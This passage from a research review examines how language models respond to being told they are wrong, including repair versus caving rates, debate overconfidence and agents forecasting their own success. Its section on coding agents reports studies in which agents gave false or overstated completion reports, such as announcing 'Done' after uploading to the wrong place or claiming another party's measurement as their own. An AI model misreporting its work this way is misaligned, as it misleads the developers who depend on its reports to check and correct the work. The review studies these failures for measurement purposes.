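The best models could solve every family, but none did so consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google's model came third on Google's own test, so the company seems unlikely to have designed it to favour itself.

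The best model's score of 92.4% means that it failed about one question family in thirteen, or about ten of the 136. Rojas misreads this as one easy question in thirteen, but a single error can be enough to fail a whole family. Small error rates add up quickly over repeated attempts. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of getting four answers in a row right, but only a 13% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

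Error rates on this exam are probably higher than on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in such a capable model. Like Humanity's Last Exam, it consists of questions that models have already got wrong, although only one model had to fail, and only once. The five models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were already several months old when the results came out. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress over the previous six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. Adding those questions would keep the exam hard in the same way.

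Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A user who only types questions should see fewer errors than the overall scores suggest, though 27% of the wrong answers had other causes.

Kelly and colleagues found that none of the 18 models was free of error, even on questions it was able to answer. If any of these models told a user that it never gets simple things wrong, the claim would be false. The results don't show overconfidence, because the researchers did not ask the models how sure they were or whether they could make mistakes. Google has released about a fifth of the questions, so outsiders can check part of the findings.

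## Experiments in which a model is told it is wrong

Correction experiments add at least one turn to a question test, in which someone objects to the model's answer and the model replies. Most of the experiments below use models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small, so they are better evidence of how correction works than of how often the newest models refuse it.

### Counting repairs and caves

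Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right and 30 wrong. A user then objects to all 100 answers.

| | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers abandoned | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 74 |
| Model B | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70 |
| Model C | 18 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 53 |

Models A and C both correct 60% of their wrong answers when challenged, so an experimenter who challenged only wrong answers would rate them equally. But C also abandons 50% of its right answers when challenged, compared with 20% for A, and ends with 21 fewer right answers than A.

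Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, turns this arithmetic into a rule. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, r its repair rate and k its cave rate, then objecting to every answer changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × r − a × k

This is positive when a is below r/(r + k). For model A the break-even point is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, so its accuracy rises if it starts at 70%. For model C it is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%, so its accuracy falls. On easier questions, where A got 80% right at first, the same rates would lower its accuracy by 4 points. A model can therefore do worse on such a test simply because its initial accuracy was higher.

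The rule assumes that the user objects to right and wrong answers equally often. Real users probably object more often to wrong ones, which helps a model that gives in. If model A started at 90% accuracy, objections would still raise its accuracy if the user was more than three times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one.

### What good feedback achieves

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models feedback that was close to ideal. After each wrong answer, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. This second model had the correct answer and, for some question sets, a full worked solution, but was not allowed to reveal the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in view. The models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three of Meta's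 Llama models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The nine question sets included competition mathematics, long multiplication, trivia and multiple-choice exams.

Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared this plateau with the accuracy of an ideal model that used all the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below that level on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there amounts to a handful of problems.

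Faulty feedback explains only part of the shortfall. The model o4-mini sorted the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts by their cause. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to resistance to feedback, depending on the question set and the version of Claude, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

"Resistance" here covers both a model that accepts the criticism but still fails to find the right answer and one that repeats its mistake. The multiple-choice questions give better evidence that models fail to change their answers. A model that eliminated each rejected option would answer a four-option question correctly by its fourth attempt, but the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. When Jiang and colleagues made two Llama models avoid answers that had already failed, accuracy improved but still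 fell short of the target, so repetition was only part of the problem.

When asked whether they understood the feedback, the models answered yes more than 95% of the time, and they just as often said they would update their understanding. They gave these assurances before both successful and failed attempts, so a user could not have used them to tell which errors would persist.

If confidence blocks correction, as Bayes' rule suggests it can, the most persistent errors should be the ones a model is surest of. Jiang and colleagues ruled out overconfidence as a cause in an early version of their paper, but the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reports that high-confidence answers resisted correction. They sampled 50 answers per question and used semantic entropy, which is low when the answers agree. Feedback repaired almost none of the errors when entropy was low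 and roughly 40% to 80% when it was high. But they describe drawing the samples after the model had seen the feedback. A model that still gives the same wrong answer 50 times has already failed to use the feedback, so part of this relationship may be built into the measure.

The experiment has no cave rate. Jiang and colleagues challenged only wrong answers and kept every right one, so accuracy could not fall.

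*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measures how much a user's criticism adds to a second attempt. A large and a small model each revised flawed responses, with and without a user's comment on the flaw. For 2,000 responses with planted flaws, the comment raised the share of flaws fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. For 1,000 cases with more natural flaws, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. These gains are compatible with *Feedback Friction*, in which models also improved with feedback but still left some errors uncorrected. Here, the large model failed to fix about one in nine of the natural flaws that users pointed out.

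### A model's own errors and other people's

When no one objects, models seldom take back a wrong answer they have just given, even if they can recognise the error in a separate conversation. One possible reason is that the answer is their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the wrong answer is placed at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the error at some length when it came from the user, but ended the reply right after the error when it was in the model's own reply.

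Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's)/(accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error was the user's and in 20% when the error was its own, its blind spot would be 75%. Fourteen openly available models without built-in reasoning averaged 64.5%, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The models could evidently fix many of their own errors, because they fixed the same ones when they were presented as the user's.

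Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Tsui connects this with training data. In the ordinary post-training datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, while most of the datasets generated by reasoning models contain many. A model that has rarely seen writers correct themselves may not correct itself unless something prompts it.

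The blind spot matters much less for errors that models make on their own. Tsui collected such errors and showed them to the models as if they came from the user, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So for most natural errors, the source of the error can't explain why a model fails to object, and the model may not recognize the error at all.

The comparison also changes both the apparent author of the error and when the model can respond to it. The model can comment on an error in the user's message in a new turn, but it has to interrupt itself to correct one in its own reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two. In an ordinary dispute, the user's objection gives the model a new turn anyway, so the blind spot is evidence about errors that no one points out rather than about corrections that a model refuses.

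### Debaters who both expect to win

An objection with any merit should make a model less sure of itself. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, using 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model argued an assigned side in three speeches and after each speech privately estimated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should average 50.

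The models' estimates of their chances of winning averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, which they wrote without seeing the other side's case, and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 62% of the debates, both models ended up putting their chances at 75% or more.

A strong model might reasonably expect to beat a weak one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models began at 50.0% on average and finished at 57.1%. In another variation, the researchers prompted each model to think about why its opponent might win, and the rise shrank to about 3 points.

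These results don't depend on knowing who won. This matters because the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. College debaters showed a similar pattern in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, putting their own chances at about 65% on average, although their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

The debates are less informative about correction. A policy motion has no correct answer, so the debates can't show whether a model fixes an error or abandons a right answer. Each model was also instructed to argue its side, and by the end its context included three of its own speeches doing so. A model that grows more confident under those conditions may not do so when a user disputes a fact such as a date.

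### Attachment to an answer and overreaction to criticism

The same model can both refuse correction and cave. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured both behaviors with two-option questions, such as whether the town of Ban Pa Sak lies at latitude 16.8 or 25.3. After the model answered, the researchers sent it a message about another language model's answer to the same question. The message gave this adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and either stated whether the adviser had chosen the same option or withheld its choice. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its advice and accuracy.

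In half the trials, they also hid the model's own first answer by replacing it with "xx". The main model was Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. If the answer was visible and the adviser agreed or gave no choice, Gemma never changed it.

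Some of the changes in the hidden condition are due to chance, because the model's output is partly random. But the question and the model's knowledge were the same in both conditions, so showing the model an answer labeled as its own seems to have been enough to make it keep that answer.

Criticism, by contrast, influenced the models too much. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a. Bayes' rule multiplies the model's odds of 4 to 1 by 3/7, which leaves 12 to 7, or 63%. The model should keep b but be less sure of it. If the adviser had picked b, the model's confidence should have risen to 90%. Disagreement should therefore lower confidence by 17 points in this case, while agreement should raise it by only 10, so comparing the raw changes would be misleading. Kumaran and colleagues instead compared each change with the change Bayes' rule prescribes.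 By that standard, the models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that supported them. The researchers report the same attachment to first answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

These two tendencies fit the Bing dispute better than the off-switch game does. Bing gave in at the first objection, and the date it then defended appeared in the conversation as its own answer. The fit is only suggestive, because Kumaran and colleagues gave one round of advice, without an argument, and it came from another model rather than an annoyed user.

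A University of Arizona study in *Scientific Reports* tested seven older models in longer conversations. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-R1, according to the university's press release (Kelley, *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*). The researchers repeated false statements to the models over the course of a conversation. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to end up affirming them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven gave way more easily on obscure topics, which is reasonable up to a point, since anyone should defer more readily on matters they know little about. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. For those models, a measure of how often they gave way after one challenge would depend on when the experimenter stopped.

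DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model in the study, but Kelley attributes this mostly to sarcastic replies that nobody could interpret reliably, so the ranking may reflect a grading problem. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time when given a second chance. The Claude models in *Feedback Friction* came close to that rate on long multiplication but fell well short on competition mathematics, even with up to ten attempts. The most likely explanation is that the questions differed in difficulty, since withdrawing a false statement is easier than solving a competition problem.

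*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known technologies, and a judge chose an answer before and after reading the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

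Nobody told these judges that they were wrong, but the break-even rule applies to any event that can change an answer. It makes the contrast between people and models less striking, because the models had far more correct answers to lose. A judge who starts at 41% gains if the repair rate is more than about 0.7 times the cave rate, while a judge who starts at 85% gains only if it is more than about 5.7 times the cave rate. Carro and colleagues also gave some models a false belief to start from, to make the comparison fairer, and the results across all settings ranged from clear gains to losses.

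A more worrying result came from the group experiments, in which copies of one model deliberated as a panel of judges. Minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer did, even when the correct judges had reported more confidence. In panels of different models, minorities with the wrong answer gave it up more often, so users probably shouldn't ask another copy of the same model for a second opinion.

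### Whether stubbornness and caving are one trait

Lee's *Room to Reconsider* tests whether a single readiness to change answers explains both why models correct wrong answers and why they abandon right ones when challenged. If it does, a developer could not make a model less likely to abandon right answers without also making it less likely to correct wrong ones. Lee tested four small open models, Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and OLMo-2 with 7 billion, on four-option questions from MMLU and from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After each answer the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model replied freely up to a set length, and Lee then read its final choice from the probabilities it assigned to the four letters.

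| Model and questions | Longest reply allowed | Repair rate | Cave rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 12% | 8% | −1.3 points |
| | 1,024 tokens | 43% | 14% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 22% | 13% | −2.6 points |
| | 1,024 tokens | 43% | 13% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 21% | 4% | −0.1 points |
| | 1,024 tokens | 50% | 4% | +3.9 points |
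| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 tokens | 27% | 17% | +1.2 points |
| | 1,024 tokens | 34% | 20% | +2.2 points |

A limit of 96 tokens, roughly 70 words, makes the model answer before it has finished working through the question. With more room, the Qwen models repaired about two to three and a half times as many of their errors, while their cave rates changed much less. An evaluator who allowed only short replies would have concluded that pushback doesn't help these models or does some harm, even though the same challenge made them more accurate when they could reply at length. The gains with long replies are statistically solid for Qwen3 but not for OLMo-2, which also lost 1.2 points on ARC. The break-even rule accounts for that loss, because OLMo-2's starting accuracy of 76.6% was above its break-even point of 74.2%.

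OLMo-2's results also show why an evaluator should check whether a model changed its answer rather than whether it apologized. When OLMo-2 gave long replies on MMLU, it began 80% of them by conceding something to the user but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers.

Lee tested whether a single tendency leads models both to correct wrong answers and to abandon right ones when challenged. Lee recorded each model's internal state after the challenge but before the reply, then trained a classifier on these states, using only questions the model had first answered wrongly, to predict which errors it would correct. If one tendency lay behind both behaviours, the same classifier should also predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies it did, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69, and it improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone, but with long replies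 it added nothing to those predictions.

The model's internal state was the same whether its reply was short or long, so the difference must come from what it wrote next. When it had to answer quickly, its state at the moment of the challenge partly determined whether it would change its answer, and whether that answer was right mattered less. When it could work through the question again, the outcome depended more on what it found. Lee's result doesn't rule out a shared tendency that appears only during the reasoning.

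Lee reduced Qwen3-4B's cave rate from 6.1% to zero by altering the model's internal state, but the repair rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, as the one-trait theory predicts. The model had to answer without reasoning in this test, which is the condition in which caving and repair go together, so the same intervention might reduce repair less when the model gives long replies.

Confidence only partly explained why a model gave in when told it was wrong. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers it had assigned a probability of at least 90%.

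In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) reaches a less hopeful result about bare challenges. The models answered trivia and similar short-answer questions without answer options. They were again mostly small, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and one Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. Tran separated telling the model that its answer is wrong from supplying another answer, which users usually do together.

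The models' responses depended mainly on whether the user supplied an answer. They fixed many errors when given the correct answer, whether or not the user also said that they were wrong, and they abandoned many right answers when given a plausible wrong one. When the user said only "I think that's wrong", the models wavered on right answers but did not fix wrong ones. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 usually copied the supplied answer word for word, so a fixed error in this experiment is weak evidence that the model evaluated the correction.

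Tran then followed 81 errors that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had repeated when asked once more. Asking again several times repaired two of them, and starting a fresh conversation repaired none. Supplying the correct answer repaired 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. When the model had the option of abstaining, it did so on 94% of these errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had been getting right. The pattern held in repeat experiments on four models, with repair rates below 15% in every one when nobody supplied an answer.

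The models responded to a retrieved document in much the same way as to a user. When Tran gave them one sentence from a search, they corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors if the sentence contained the correct answer and at most 16% if it did not. Sentences without the answer also led models to abandon right answers, and in the worst case a model abandoned 70% of them.

Tran and Lee asked different kinds of question, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether "that's wrong" can help a model correct itself. Lee's questions listed the correct answer among the options, and a second round of reasoning helps with many of them. Tran asked for a fact in a few words and told the model to answer briefly. Thinking for longer will not supply a fact the model lacks, such as who painted a picture. The 81 errors had also persisted through a second request, so they were harder to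 repair than errors in general. The difference between the kinds of question may also explain some of the resistance in *Feedback Friction*, where the feedback described the mistake but did not give the answer.

In the exchange about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the user did supply an answer. Tran's results suggest that a small model would probably have switched from 1930 to 1932, and might have switched to 1935 just as readily if the user had said so. Not every model accepts a supplied answer, since Gemini 3 rejected the correct year when Karpathy gave it with evidence. To find out whether larger models weigh a correction or are merely less likely to copy it, researchers would need to test a model the size of Gemini 3 with a supplied answer, a bare challenge and real evidence on the same questions. None of these experiments did so.

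## Experiments in which agents predict and judge their own work

When a user asks an agent to repair a program, the agent returns changed files and a report that the repair is done. The user can check that report only by reading the code or running it, whereas they could simply look up a fact such as the year a bridge opened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand over a task and come back to a report, and agents that resume a long job from the notes of an earlier session. In both cases, the report or notes may be the only account of the work that anyone reads.

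Errors also carry forward from one step to the next. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine leading models 69 programming projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. Agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a pass, but only 14% of those that followed a failure. Part of this gap probably reflects difficulty, since a project with one hard step is likely to have others. Separating the two causes would require starting each step from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work.

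### False reports of finished work

Yang and colleagues took 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared each with the agent's log of commands and results. In 162 of the reports (37%), they found at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported. A report on successful work can still contain a false claim, so 37% is not the share of tasks that failed. For example, one agent created four to-do items as intended but wrongly reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14.

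To find out what agents get wrong, they also collected 339 claims that an agent had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". The agent really had passed the tests, but they didn't check the upload. Because every case includes an admission, the collection can't show how often agents refuse a valid correction.

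Zeng and colleagues graded each step with tests that were mostly hidden from the agent and classified a sample of 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing feature. It did the same in 73% of passed steps, so a report of completion is only weak evidence of success.

| | Share of all steps that failed | Share that failed when reported complete |
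|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

Most steps had to pass every check to count as successful, so some steps graded as failures may have been nearly finished. But the agents were not short of time. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the time allowed.

Agents often stopped because their own tests passed. If an agent misreads the task, its tests are likely to contain the same misreading. *FeatureArc* (2026), which also has agents extend their own code in stages, measured how often the hidden tests failed even though the agent's own tests had passed. This happened 29% of the time after a successful stage and 76% of the time after a failed one. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error.

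Some false reports of success may involve no judgment. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,879 failed runs that ended with such an entry, and in 1,425 of them (76%) the agent had written "success". The analysis left out two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, so their entries don't show what the model would have answered if asked whether the task had worked.

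An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the record of their work. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. The paper found no contradictions in the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but the pattern is plausible because an agent has less reason to invent a failure than to overlook one.

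An agent that falsely reports its work as done isn't necessarily overconfident, because it may have seen signs of the problem and left them out of its report. In one of Zeng and colleagues' runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required 0. It accepted the result because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. The matplotlib agent made a different kind of false report by listing someone else's measurement among its own results. To measure an agent's confidence in its work, researchers have to ask the agent how confident it is.

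### Forecasts before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents predict and judge their own success on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that require, on average, changes to 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A separate copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success, so strictly speaking the agent that did the work was not judging itself.

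Before the work began, the forecaster had the task description and the existing code. During the work, it saw the agent's progress a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. It could read files but not run the tests. In another version of the review, it was prompted to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
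|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the work | 35 points | 77 points | 37 points |
| Overconfidence after the work | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence after a search for bugs | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

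In the most quoted result, Gemini reviewed its finished work and gave it an average 77% chance of success, when the true rate was 22%. Its forecasts before the work were even further off, averaging 99%. All three models were overconfident before and after the work.

For all three, forecasts made before the work were slightly better than reviews made afterwards at separating successes from failures, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the reviewer gives higher estimates when a change looks plausible. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need the exact name of a setting. The reviewer gave 82% after examining the tidy code, but the change failed.

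This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. GPT's AUROC has a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. None of the three differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues consider it suggestive that all three point the same way, but three independent differences would all point that way by chance one time in eight, and these are not independent because the models worked on the same tasks.

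The agents' forecasts of success fell as they worked. Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT's average dropped from 67% to 47% and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which is below Claude's true success rate. This growing doubt did little to show which runs would fail, because average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points throughout. Claude's forecasts fell a little more in the runs that succeeded. Gemini's forecasts did become somewhat more informative, with AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the last.

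Asking the reviewer to search for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. Across all models, the share of failed changes that reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45%. On one failed task, the ordinary reviewer gave a sensible-looking one-line addition an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would discard the new information and gave the addition a 25% chance. Searching for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

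Part of this gain comes only from lowering the estimates in general. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful changes and 12 on failed ones, so the search didn't help GPT tell them apart. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates gave a calibration error of 1 point, compared with 30. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed changes and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. That would be a real improvement in judgment, but with so few tasks neither difference is statistically significant.

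The agents' overconfidence isn't explained by a preference for their own work. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own. Both may have noticed that GPT's changes were better, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks.

### What it costs to accept every claim

Gemini's figures can illustrate the risk of trusting an agent's assessment of its own work. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 22 and claims to have solved 77, including all 22 real successes. A reviewer who accepts every claim accepts 55 failures, so 71% of the accepted work is faulty. The example is hypothetical because Gemini's 77% is a mean forecast, not a count of claims, and a model could produce that average by forecasting 77% for every task.

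This case also favours the agent, because its claims include every real success. If its claims were unrelated to the results, about 17 of the 77 would be successes and 60 would be failures, and the reviewer would reject 5 good pieces of work. Gemini's AUROC of 0.51 after the work is closer to this second case.

### Whether forecasts affect decisions

An agent's forecast could also help it decide which tasks to take on. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. They switched off written reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before making its prediction. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident,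 but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

The researchers then offered each model nine paid contracts in a row, each for one Python task. Success earned a dollar, failure cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. They chose the contracts so that the model could solve about half of them, and repeated the experiment with 512 sequences. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, a model should accept a contract when its chance of success is above 50%. A model that believes its chance is 80% expects to earn 60 cents per contract, but if its true chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average.

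After each contract it accepted, the model was told whether it had succeeded. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become only slightly less overconfident and no better at telling which contracts it could solve, but declining more offers let it use the ability it already had to tell them apart. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every contract and made about zero profit. Even after failing half the time, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average.

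The models' stated confidence predicted what they did, and their decisions were roughly rational, though cautious, given the probabilities they stated. The losses came mainly from estimates that were too high, so better estimates should lead to better decisions.

In a third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, after every tool call, estimated their chance of success. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The models with built-in reasoning did no better than the others.

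Barkan and colleagues' result conflicts with that of Kaddour and colleagues, who saw confidence fall. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues had the agent judge its progress in the same conversation as its work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues showed the work to a separate copy and asked it to look for signs of confusion. The debaters who grew more confident of winning could also see their own speeches. Having its own work in its context may therefore raise an agent's confidence, although neither experiment isolates this effect.

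Barkan and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that early forecasts are generally better than later reviews. In their experiment, which used about five times as many tasks, four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing a task than after the first tool call.

### Training an agent to forecast its success

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, writes a confidence from 0 to 100 beside each action. The number is meant to be the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, since in a long task several different actions may be reasonable at any one step. During training on live tasks, the agent makes six attempts at each task, and the outcome of an attempt becomes the label for all its steps. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success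 and 0 for failure, each step earns

1 − (c − Y)²

This is the Brier score turned into a reward. If an attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, the agent earns 0.84 on average by stating 20% and only 0.35 by stating 90%. A second, smaller reward keeps the agent from giving nearly the same number every time.

When Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs in three text environments, its AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the step number and reply length scored between 0.79 and 0.86. Failed attempts run longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. The agent's numbers could also look informative because some tasks are easy. Neither effect would show that the agent has foresight, meaning that it can tell whether a particular attempt is going well.

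Hathidara therefore calculates AUROC in four ways, each comparing different steps. The table gives the changes for the training version with the largest overall gain, tested on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment.

| What the score compares | What could raise the score | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Any step of a success with any step of a failure | Easy tasks, position in the attempt, foresight | +0.101 |
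| Average confidence on different tasks | Easy tasks | +0.072 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Position in the attempt, foresight | −0.092 (not significant) |
| Attempts at the same task, at the same step | Foresight | +0.035 (not significant) |

The last row covers whole attempts, and the others cover only the first three steps, where a formula based on the step number scores no better than chance.

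The agent mainly learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. In a test without random sampling, the untrained agent put its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step of every task. After training, its first estimate gave some information about whether it would succeed. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, depending on the version. The agent still solved only about one in five tasks.

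Expected calibration error also fell, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that failure is common. Only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

The evidence that the agents lack foresight is weaker than the evidence that they got better at recognising hard tasks. Improvement in foresight can be measured only on tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, and there were only 7 to 13 of these, depending on the version. In TextWorld, another text environment, the scores for attempts at the same task did improve in the first few steps. A control run could not establish whether the accuracy reward caused this or the agent had just learned to state its confidence more reliably. On this evidence, a developer could use a trained agent's confidence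 estimates to decide which tasks to pass to a person, but probably not to decide when to stop an attempt that has started to go wrong.

### Predicting success without asking the agent

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted an agent's success from its internal activity, the lists of numbers that its network computes as it runs. They tested three small open models, with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters, on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. One method recorded the network's internal state at the end of each action, averaged these states over the run and trained a simple classifier to predict success from the average. A second method tracked how the state changed from one point in the run to the next.

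| Basis of the prediction | AUROC across nine combinations of model and task type |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| Pattern of token probabilities over the run | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| Changes in internal state | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Internal state at each action | 0.65 to 0.84 |

One of the two internal methods had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations. The internal states therefore contained information about success that these summaries of token probability missed. Mammen and colleagues did not ask the agents for their stated confidence, so the comparison can't show whether the agents could have reported this information themselves. The classifier, rather than the agent, makes the prediction, and training it requires many runs with known outcomes.

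Hathidara's distinction between recognising a hard task and detecting that a run has gone wrong also applies here. Each model attempted each task once, so none had both a successful and a failed attempt at the same task to compare. The classifier may have learned only to recognise hard tasks.

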